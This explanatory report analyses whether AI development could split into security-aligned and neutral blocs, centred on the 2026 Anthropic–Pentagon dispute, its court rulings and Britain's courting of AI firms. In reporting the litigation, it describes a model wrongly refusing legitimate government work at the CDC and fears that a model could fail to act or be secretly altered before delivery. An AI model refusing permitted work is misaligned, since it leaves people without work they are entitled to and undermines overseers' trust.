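# Security-aligned and neutral blocs in AI development

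## What the division would consist of

The development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could divide between two groups of countries, a security-aligned bloc and a neutral bloc. Governments in the security-aligned bloc would prioritise defence and intelligence needs when deciding how companies supply AI models and who may use them. Governments in the neutral bloc would offer AI companies a base outside the rivalry of the great powers. Neither bloc exists yet in a settled form, and it is unclear whether either could.

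The question became practical in 2026. In February the Pentagon demanded the right to use the models of Anthropic, an American AI company, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in March the government designated it a supply chain risk, which bars a supplier's products from specified government contracts. The government lost one lawsuit over the designation in August and won another in September, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In June an American export order briefly barred all foreigners from using Anthropic's best models. Britain, Switzerland, Singapore and the Gulf states presented themselves as stable or neutral places for AI work. Two groups of countries also formed around the great powers. In December 2025 the United States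 launched Pax Silica, a non-binding group meant to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals, and in July 2026 China and partner states founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

Observers disagree about what should happen next. Advocates of national-security alignment hold that an elected government, not a company, should decide how the state uses a decisive technology. Advocates of neutral hubs want places where developers and their customers can work without a great power's defence ministry dictating terms. A third camp wants middle powers, countries with real economic or diplomatic weight but no leading AI company of their own, to agree on common rules and bargain together. Much of the disagreement is about facts: whether a host country can shield a company from its home government, whether a country can stay outside both the American and the Chinese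 group, whether defence controls push companies abroad, and how a division would affect safety standards and cooperation.

### How frontier AI is made, and where

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Only a few companies, referred to here as developers, can afford to train one. During training, computers adjust billions of numbers inside the model until its output fits the patterns in a very large dataset. The largest training runs last more than 100 days and need thousands of specialised chips.

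American firms design most AI chips. Nvidia's account for over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. But one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures virtually every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey. *AI Chip Components*, a data project of the research group Epoch AI, tracks the main parts and shows that TSMC makes the logic circuits and then packages them with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, lead in making that memory, together with Micron of the United States. The Dutch company ASML is another bottleneck further up the chain, because it builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines needed to produce high-end chips, as Bego (2026) describes in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment could reconfigure the...*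 for the London policy institute Chatham House. US-led restrictions have kept ASML's most advanced technology from China since 2019, and China is spending state money on a machine of its own.

Finished chips go into data centres, of which the United States had 5,427 in 2025, more than ten times as many as any other country. Computing power is a better measure, because the number of data centres is a poor guide to what they can do. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated from customs records that since 2022, 72 per cent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The older figures of 75 and 15 per cent, which are still cited, come from Epoch AI's count of large chip clusters as of May 2025. Because the methods differ, the two estimates do not show that China's share fell. China's figure is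 also less certain than the American one, because smuggled chips may make up roughly a third of its total.

A data centre can stand in one country and belong to a company from another. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A developer could therefore move its head office to Zurich and keep training its models in an American company's data centre in Texas.

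Capital is about as unevenly distributed as computing power. According to figures Bego cites, companies in the United States attracted 75 per cent of the world's venture capital for AI in 2025, against 6 per cent for the European Union and 5 per cent each for Britain and China. The Chinese figure understates total investment in AI there, because the state supplied about $56 billion of the estimated $98 billion.

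Skilled staff are spread more widely, and the would-be neutral countries have some to offer. Stanford HAI counts about 110 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 inhabitants in both Switzerland and Singapore, the highest rates in its data, compared with 65 in the United States. The totals are about 10,000 people in Switzerland, 6,600 in Singapore and 220,520 in the United States. The data exclude China and cover everyone who publishes or invents in AI, few of whom have ever trained a frontier model. The American lead rests partly on immigration, which is weakening. The survey's measure of net inflow, a twelve-month average, fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025.

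All this produces a trained model, which is in effect a very large file of numbers. American institutions produced 50 notable models in 2025, Chinese ones 30 and South Korean ones 5. Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong had one each. Epoch AI picks these models by hand for their influence as well as their performance, so a notable model need not be a frontier model, and the counts if anything overstate the capabilities of the countries at the bottom.

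The last layer is access. In 2025 developers offered 45 of 95 notable models through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send requests to a model and receive answers while the model stays on the developer's servers. The developer can cut a customer off at any moment, and so can a government with power over the developer. When a developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone with enough hardware can run it without the developer's consent, and nobody can recall the copies. A bloc that wanted to keep its models to itself would therefore have to offer them only through an API.

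Outside the United States and China, the scarcest layers of the AI supply chain are in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which all depend on American arms or alliances for their defence. The countries that present themselves as neutral have skilled people, some data centres and, in the Gulf, a lot of money.

### Two choices that governments make separately

Governments could divide this chain through the tests, documents and permissions they require before a company may sell a model. They could also divide it by tying developers to defence through contracts, priority for military users, or legal powers to compel a company to serve.

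The United States regulates AI companies lightly but ties them closely to the government. Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American policy institute, calls the federal approach laissez-faire, meaning that private firms build the most powerful systems they can with little interference. Froman argues in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* that this freedom always came with the condition that the government would become "the ultimate power user of AI" on its own terms. The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic was an attempt to enforce that condition.

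Ireland, by contrast, combines comparatively strict AI rules with military neutrality. As a member of the European Union, it applies the EU's AI Act, which places binding duties on the makers of general-purpose models, though the EU has delayed and softened parts of the act. Ireland belongs to no military alliance and has almost no arms industry. No frontier developer has its headquarters there, so nobody knows how well this combination would last if the Irish state had such a company to call on.

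The AI Act separates the two matters by excluding systems with an explicit military or national security purpose. Germany is subject to the same act as Ireland and is home to Helsing, a maker of military AI. Bego doubts that the separation will last. Companies increasingly sell the same product to civilian and military buyers, which reduces the number of products the rules cover, and a government that fears falling behind in a security race is less willing to regulate at all. She thinks the two choices, though separate in law, are likely to move together towards closer ties and lighter regulation.

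### Three meanings of "neutral"

Switzerland is neutral under the law of war. The Hague Conventions of 1907 require a neutral state to stay out of other countries' wars and keep their troops off its territory. It may let private companies offer the warring sides use of their telegraph and telephone lines, but any restrictions must apply equally to both sides. These duties concern only armed conflict between states, so a neutral country can still join economic sanctions, as Switzerland did against Russia in 2022. They also don't protect a foreign company from orders from its own government.

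Singapore's neutrality is political non-alignment. The country belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, has no mutual defence treaty with the United States or China, and tries to stay on working terms with both. No body of law defines this position, so the government can adjust it from one issue to the next. That flexibility also makes the position hard for a company to rely on for the decades that a large investment may need.

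Britain is not neutral in either of these senses, since it is a founding member of NATO and a close intelligence partner of the United States. Its pitch to AI companies as a stable home is a commercial offer. The Gulf states make the same kind of offer, although several of them host American bases. The limits of such branding became clear early in 2026, when, as Bego recounts, Iran targeted American companies' data centres in the Gulf.

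The word "neutral" refers to law when applied to Switzerland, to foreign policy when applied to Singapore, and to marketing when applied to Britain or the Gulf. "Neutral hub" always has the marketing sense, meaning a country that advertises itself to AI firms as independent of great-power rivalry. The term also fits Switzerland and Singapore when they recruit AI firms, whatever their status in a war.

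### When a group of countries becomes a bloc

Countries form a bloc when they link their rules, suppliers and access to models, and partly close them to outsiders.

- **Closed access.** Members can obtain models, chips or computing time that outsiders cannot obtain at all, or only with a government licence. A higher price or a later release date for outsiders does not count.
- **Incompatible rules.** A product that satisfies one group's rules is unlawful or unusable in the other, so that a developer has to build two. Mere difference is not enough. Froman describes a patchwork of national rules in which American firms would need a compliance team for each country; that is expensive, but the same model can still be on sale everywhere. Mutual recognition, by which one jurisdiction accepts another's tests or certificates as its own, would remove even much of the expense.
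- **Exclusive membership.** Joining one group costs a country its place in the other, or at least the benefits of it.

A bloc requires some degree of closed access, incompatible rules and exclusive membership. Closed access alone is an export control, incompatible rules alone are a trade barrier, and exclusive membership alone is a diplomatic club.

Even the most obvious division, between the United States and China, is only partial. Access to chips is partly closed, and the effect is large. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Access to models is much less restricted, because Chinese developers publish many of theirs as open weights. Most countries are also not tied exclusively to one side. Bego lists hedging between American and Chinese products among the strategies of middle and smaller powers,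 which she says include Brazil, Pakistan and Vietnam.

A division between security-aligned and neutral countries would run along a different line. The United States and China each hold most of the layers of production, or are trying to, and both would count as security-aligned because they bind their developers to defence. China does so through its doctrine of civil–military fusion, which obliges private companies to help modernise its armed forces. Countries that advertise neutrality would have to get their chips and most of their models from one of the two, in practice mostly from the United States. The division would therefore cut through the American supply chain, separating the United States from its own customers and allies, and the neutral countries would begin with almost no layer that they could deny to the other side.

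Bego forecasts a growing number of "competing, politically aligned AI blocs" rather than two. She reasons that distrust reinforces itself. As governments draw their own AI companies into defence work, foreign customers begin to fear that the products depend on the supplier's home government, and turn to suppliers nearer home. She finds early signs of this in Europe. In a March 2026 poll, 86 per cent of Europeans thought it plausible that Washington might suddenly restrict their access to critical technology, and ASML invested €1.3 billion in the French developer Mistral in the name of strategic autonomy. Israel and South Korea already bind their technology industries tightly to their armed forces.

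If she is right, the neutral side of the supposed division would be small, because nearly every bloc would be security-aligned, each with its own armed forces in mind. She thinks the hubs may still have a chance, since companies based in countries with a reputation for the rule of law may attract talent and customers over time. She also calls her conclusions "inevitably speculative". Her forecast is most open to doubt where it claims that smaller countries can catch up. That depends heavily on buyers accepting "good enough" models instead of the best ones, perhaps after a fall in AI share prices. So far, ownership of computing power has become more concentrated, with the share held by the five big American companies rising from 63 per cent at the start of 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025.

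## The case for aligning AI developers with national security

The argument for alignment begins with the premise that an elected president and his appointees decide which lawful uses the armed forces make of a tool, and that the company selling it has no say. Voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon, but have no such power over a chief executive. Judge Gregory Katsas took this view in September 2026, when the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon and against Anthropic. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as writing that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the competing risks. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) The trade news site MeriTalk reported that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, had said in April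 that command over military operations rests with the president and the department, "not a tech company".

Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute (AFPI), states the position more carefully. In a comment AFPI published, he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a company that wants its product built into military systems and still keeps "a private veto over lawful operations".

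Anthropic accepts part of this argument. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Anthropic and the Pentagon disagree about whether a limit on use is a military decision. Anthropic considers it a term of sale, while Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, called it an attempt "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

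Commanders also need equipment that works every time. A model trained to decline certain requests will also decline some harmless or urgent ones by mistake, and nobody can list all of these in advance. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the appeals court thought the Pentagon had reason to worry that a "critical defense system" running on Anthropic's model, Claude, might "fail to engage". At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

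Anthropic bases its own case on the same unpredictability. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. A weapon running the same model could both fail to fire on command, as the Pentagon fears, and fire when it should not, as Anthropic fears.

On the reliability argument, changing the contract would also not be enough, because refusals come from training. A developer could sign whatever clause the Pentagon wanted and still deliver a model that refuses requests. Government lawyers raised a similar concern in court, that Anthropic could secretly alter a model before delivery "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If that is the danger, the armed forces need suppliers whose training they can inspect or trust, which requires a much closer relationship than an ordinary purchase.

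Another argument is that American forces could adopt AI later than China's if they have to bargain with their best suppliers over each use. Civil–military fusion already binds Chinese companies to the armed forces, so in principle a Chinese commander doesn't need a developer's approval. How much this difference matters depends on how well the Chinese doctrine works in practice and how much bargaining has held American forces back. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms already let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, both of which would matter a great deal in a contest with China.

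Anthropic's supporters draw the opposite conclusion from the comparison. Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, reports that Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, was among those who told the appeals court that the company's position strengthens America's lead in AI. In their view, the United States hurts its ability to compete if it cuts its own forces off from one of its best AI developers.

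### From a $200 million contract to a blacklisting

In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the history of the dispute, most of it uncontested. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. The government gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

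Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its policy for commercial customers, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The government knew of both limits when it granted the clearance and signed the agreement.

The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing the department, its contractors and its subcontractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Under such a clause, the supplier cannot impose limits beyond those in law. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept two. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible "that existing law was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law would not rule out the practices that worried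 it most. An advocate of alignment would reply that Congress should fill those gaps by changing the law, because a company has no mandate to do so.

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth extended the demand by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every department contract for AI services.

A military operation then worsened the disagreement. Anthropic put media reports into the court record that identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, according to *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an article on the conservative site RedState. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation while talking to a software vendor. He wrote that this made the company's attitude more dangerous at a time of active operations. Lin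 found that the record did not show whether the executive doubted the model's competence or the operation's legality, or had some other concern. Michael had not identified anything Anthropic did to stop the use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that the company did not object to it.

Michael also accused Anthropic of demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that, at a December meeting, the company's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic meant this as flexibility, but having to call a supplier in the middle of an operation would look very much like a veto to an officer. This episode supports the Pentagon's complaint more than any other in the dispute.

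When Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Lin thought the two threats contradicted each other, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. A defender of Hegseth could answer that a supplier may be both indispensable and unreliable, and that the Pentagon feared this combination.

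Amodei replied on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, allowing the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even activity unrelated to defence. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute gave him the power to order this.

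Hegseth signed the formal determination under two statutes on 3 March, and the letters reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Michael sent Amodei a draft of the contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the department to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days.

### Two statutes

The older statute, section 3252 of title 10 of the United States Code, dates from the defence authorisation act for 2011. Congress worried that a globalised technology industry had left military networks open to attack. The statute lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems where there is a risk that "an adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. The secretary must first consult procurement officials and determine in writing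 that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also explain to congressional committees which alternatives he considered.

Congress passed the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), in 2018. It applies across federal procurement, and its definition of risk differs from section 3252's in a few words that turned out to matter. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that under FASCSA the threat may come from "any person", and that the list of harmful acts ends with "or otherwise manipulate" instead of "or otherwise subvert".

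Challenges under the two statutes also go to different courts. According to Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, a supplier challenging a FASCSA exclusion must petition the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March. In California it challenged the section 3252 designation together with Trump's and Hegseth's announcements, and in Washington it challenged the FASCSA designation alone.

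### Why the courts differed

Lin suspended the government's measures with a preliminary injunction on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts and hacking, and that a company that states its terms openly and refuses to change them is not a saboteur. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Its record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures. Its rules required the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating with the company.

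Her most serious finding was that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Michael's four-page memorandum, the only official rationale for the designation, cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement. No official had raised a supply chain risk while the negotiations were private.

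The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April, without ruling on the merits, it refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of the case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital technology during a war.

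On 25 September the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas, joined by Rao, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude, in the ordinary sense of the word, when it trains the model to refuse tasks. On this reading, FASCSA requires no bad motive. The definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and the judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", as quoted in the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because the statute in her case refers to an adversary. The court also gave the government more latitude. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), it asked only whether the secretary's determination was reasonable and resolved ambiguities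 in his favour because national security was at stake.

The wording of the statutes partly explains why one designation could be blocked while the other remained in place. The courts also took different views of the facts.

Unrebutted evidence in the California case showed that Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off Claude once the Pentagon has installed it. The installed model is static, and any change requires a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and cloud providers test before use. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The D.C. Circuit, however, considered Anthropic's control over training enough to let it interfere with a model in military use. The majority also relied on past refusals of tasks requested by government users. The refusals that Lin discusses occurred at the Centers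 for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency that was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. They show that trained restrictions can block legitimate work, but they are weak evidence about how Claude Gov would behave in combat.

The free-speech rulings are harder to reconcile. Both courts accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and had been harmed, but the D.C. Circuit found no causal link between the two. It concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, noting that the department had tolerated years of the company's advocacy and kept negotiating after Amodei published his warnings. Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the continued negotiations. She reasoned that if the Pentagon was still close to signing a contract with Anthropic,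 it could hardly have believed the company was a saboteur, and the designation looked like a public punishment alongside the real talks. The courts may have differed partly because Lin was reviewing the hostile announcements of 27 February as well as a designation, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the FASCSA designation.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented in Washington. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so covers only subversive or deceptive acts. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Frazier similarly argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words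 point to a different kind of threat.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It accused the majority of turning a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. A week later, 17 former national security officials who had served under presidents of both parties filed a supporting brief. They included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and the former national security advisers Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice. They wrote that Hegseth had put "conclusion first and justification later" by announcing the designation four days before he formally made it, MeriTalk reported.

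AFPI urged the court to leave the ruling alone, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose to the world (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). On this argument, a developer that describes its product as dangerous has given the state a reason to want control over it. The government filed its reply on 18 November and argued that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance for the full court to settle (Foretek, 2026).

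Two days later the court had not said whether it would rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks it probably will, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not much to base a forecast on, and full courts seldom grant such petitions.

### What other developers accepted

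Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and that they had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. His January order applies the same position to any developer seeking a new Pentagon contract for AI services, because these contracts now include an "any lawful use" provision.

Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon. OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". In a memo to staff that The Information published, Amodei called the layer "safety theater" and described much of what they said about it as lies. He was writing about a competitor that had just replaced his company, so his description of the terms is not neutral. But if the layer can block requests, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI a kind of technical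 restraint that the D.C. Circuit later called manipulation. The government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model. By its own account, the government treated Anthropic as different because it did not trust the company.

Some employees of rivals OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Trade associations that represent much of the technology industry also filed briefs supporting the company.

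### Safeguards as a commercial liability

The former officials object that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". A developer that expects to lose customers over a restriction has a reason never to adopt it.

Anthropic's experience gives this some support. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm, and one partner switched to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defence. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 per cent and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. It made these estimates as a litigant, and they include the effects of Hegseth's wider ban on commercial dealings, which Lin struck down. The D.C. Circuit was sceptical of the claimed harm to the company's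 reputation and noted that its reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. But Lin's injunction had blocked most of the measures since late March, so the valuation is weak evidence of what the full set would have cost Anthropic, and even weaker evidence of what it would cost a smaller developer with fewer civilian customers.

Lawyers for contractors worry about how far the reasoning extends. The National Law Review points out that a software provider that can cut off a customer for non-payment could "deny" the government access, and that one that can send out updates could "manipulate" its product. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the trade association CCIA also objects to the wider range of conduct that now counts as a risk.

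The government and its allies reply that a company remains free to keep its safeguards, criticise the Pentagon and sell to everyone else. The surviving designation covers only defence work, and other federal agencies may still buy from Anthropic. The power is also limited, because the secretary must find that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the D.C. Circuit applied the last condition generously. It accepted that the Pentagon wanted a "clean break" and did not require it to review Claude's uses system by system.

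Nobody in the litigation denies that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. Lin says so repeatedly, and Amodei offered several times to help the department move to another vendor. The government's best practical reason for going further is that cancelling its own contracts would not remove Claude from its contractors' products. Lin answered that Michael's memorandum never mentioned this problem and that ordinary procurement rules already address risky subcontractors.

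Even the narrower ban is unsettled in practice. By mid-October the Pentagon had not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly, according to Steptoe. Contractors also have to decide whether using a personnel or accounting tool built on Claude counts as part of performing a defence contract, and some may drop Anthropic altogether to be safe. The cost of a safeguard therefore depends heavily on how much of a developer's business comes from companies that also work for the Pentagon.

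## The case for neutral hubs and the incentives behind it

Advocates of neutral hubs think the argument over whether the president or the company should command an AI model leaves out most of the people who use it. Foreign customers cannot vote in American elections and have no say in Anthropic's usage policy, yet either the president or the company can cut them off from a service their businesses depend on. Advocates propose a hub in a stable country outside the great-power rivalry. Developers there would get rules that don't change with every quarrel in Washington or Beijing, their customers would have less reason to fear interference by a foreign government, and engineers from the rival powers could work together.

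Alexandre Meldem makes the claim about rules most boldly. He works for Deep Tech Nation Switzerland, a foundation that the bank UBS and the telecoms company Swisscom set up to promote the country's technology industry. In Swissinfo's *In AI arms race, Swiss neutrality is double-edged sword*, he calls political neutrality a "strategic advantage" for companies working on frontier technologies and says the recent controversies around American AI companies "would never happen in Switzerland". Kerry Goh, an investor who helped a startup settle in Singapore, makes the case about customers. He says in a report on the news site AsiaOne that an address there "gives a lot of comfort" to international clients because it puts a startup's intellectual property beyond the controls of both China and the United States. Both men have an interest in the claims they make, since Meldem is paid to promote Switzerland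 and Goh has money in the startup.

The governments behind these offers hope to gain jobs and tax revenue, a share of the world's scarce AI researchers, a say in the rules for AI, some protection against losing access to foreign models, and export sales to customers who are wary of Washington or Beijing.

### Britain's offer to Anthropic

Jobs are the most visible of these gains. Constantin (2026), in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*, reports that AI companies took 565,000 square feet of London office space in the first four months of 2026, compared with 211,000 in all of 2025 and 130,000 in 2024. But the American newcomers compete with British startups for engineers, which drives up the cost of hiring them.

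Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, was promoting the city to AI investors before Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon. At the opening of the first SXSW London festival in 2025, he described an open, "values-led" technology hub and stressed its political stability, according to City AM's *Sadiq Khan pitches London as AI hub despite sector concerns*. After Anthropic was blacklisted, he made the pitch to the company directly. In early March 2026 he wrote to Dario Amodei, praising Anthropic's "steadfastness" and offering it a "stable, proportionate and pro-innovation environment", according to City AM's *Sadiq Khan invites Anthropic to move to London*. GMX's *Sadiq Khan invites Anthropic to expand in London* quotes him as also telling Amodei that Washington's behaviour was "a clear attempt to intimidate and punish Anthropic".

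The national government was more discreet. Officials at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology drew up proposals that ranged from a bigger London office to a dual listing, under which Anthropic's shares would trade in London as well as New York. The Financial Times revealed the plans on 5 April, and *Britain woos Anthropic expansion after US defence clash, FT says* (Shah, 2026) adds that the prime minister's office supported the work. Officials intended to put the proposals to Amodei when he visited in late May. City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash* quotes a person who knew the plans calling the dual listing "the dream". Peter Kyle, the business secretary, played the matter down, describing Anthropic as one of many fast-growing companies he wanted to see invest more in Britain.

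On 16 April Anthropic, which then had a little over 200 people in London, announced that it would take space for 800 in the city's Knowledge Quarter, the district around King's Cross where Google, OpenAI and Meta also have offices. The National's *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute* (2026) reports that Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in northern Europe, the Middle East and Africa, cited as reasons an "exceptional pool of AI talent" and British institutions that understand AI safety.

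Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October with a plan to list on Nasdaq in New York (Koopman, 2026, *Anthropic reveals $80bn loss as AI giant files for blockbuster IPO*). Its shares began trading there on 19 November, after what *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) calls the largest listing on record. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in the offering and was raising another $26 billion from private buyers, including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia.

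British savers could still buy shares through Hargreaves Lansdown (2026), an investment platform that took applications from £250, but this was part of the offering Anthropic had registered with the American securities regulator. The British sale went through a "public offer platform", a scheme originally meant to help smaller British companies raise money. The scheme spares companies from writing a British prospectus, and SpaceX had used it for that purpose in June, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Said To Plan UK Share Offering Via RetailBook*. British retail investors bought about $300 million of Anthropic shares, less than 0.5% of the offering. ANP's *Europese beleggers stappen voor 1,1 miljard dollar in Anthropic* reports that small investors in mainland Europe bought $801 million.

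London was never a strong candidate. By September 2025 it had dropped out of the world's top 20 markets for new listings, behind Mexico and Oman, according to Semafor's *London's IPO slump intensifies pressure on Starmer government* (2025). A company that needed tens of billions of dollars was likely to go where investors had that much to invest, whatever it thought of the government there.

### Whether the dispute brought Anthropic to London

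Like Anthropic, OpenAI had about 200 people in London in the spring of 2026, and in the same week as Anthropic it announced a much larger office there, with room for 544, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*. The Pentagon had just blacklisted Anthropic and signed an agreement with OpenAI. That both companies were expanding suggests that the quarrel with Washington is not the main reason for an American developer to expand in London.

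OpenAI had already named London its largest research hub outside the United States on 26 February, the day before Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Business Recorder's *OpenAI to make London its biggest research hub outside US* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, credited Britain's talent and universities. London researchers are to run key parts of frontier model development, including evaluation and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend), according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026). Khan also welcomed this announcement, UKTN (2026) notes, so within about a week he had courted both Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's terms, and OpenAI, which replaced it.

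Anthropic took space for four times its London staff, while OpenAI took space for less than three times its own. The dispute may explain part of the gap, if it made Anthropic want to spread its political risk. Anthropic's growth may also explain part of it, since its revenue rose from $1.1 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

The timing also does not suggest that the ministry's proposals secured the office. Anthropic announced the office about six weeks before the visit at which officials meant to present the proposals. Officials may well have talked to the company earlier, and City AM describes weeks of intensifying effort, but only six weeks passed between the blacklisting and the announcement, and companies seldom find and agree on premises for 800 people that quickly.

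Anthropic was already growing in Europe before the dispute. In 2025 it announced more than 100 new European jobs, mainly in Dublin and London, shortly after opening a small research office in Zurich. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI were both looking for more office space in Dublin, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Seek More Office Space to Expand in Europe* (2025).

Anthropic was also growing in the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Seeks New Manhattan Office Space in NYC Expansion* (2026) reports that in January the company was looking for 250,000 to 450,000 square feet of office space in New York. Even the lower figure is more than all AI companies together took in London in 2025. After the blacklisting, Anthropic went ahead with plans for its first Washington office, which suggests it did not intend to leave the country.

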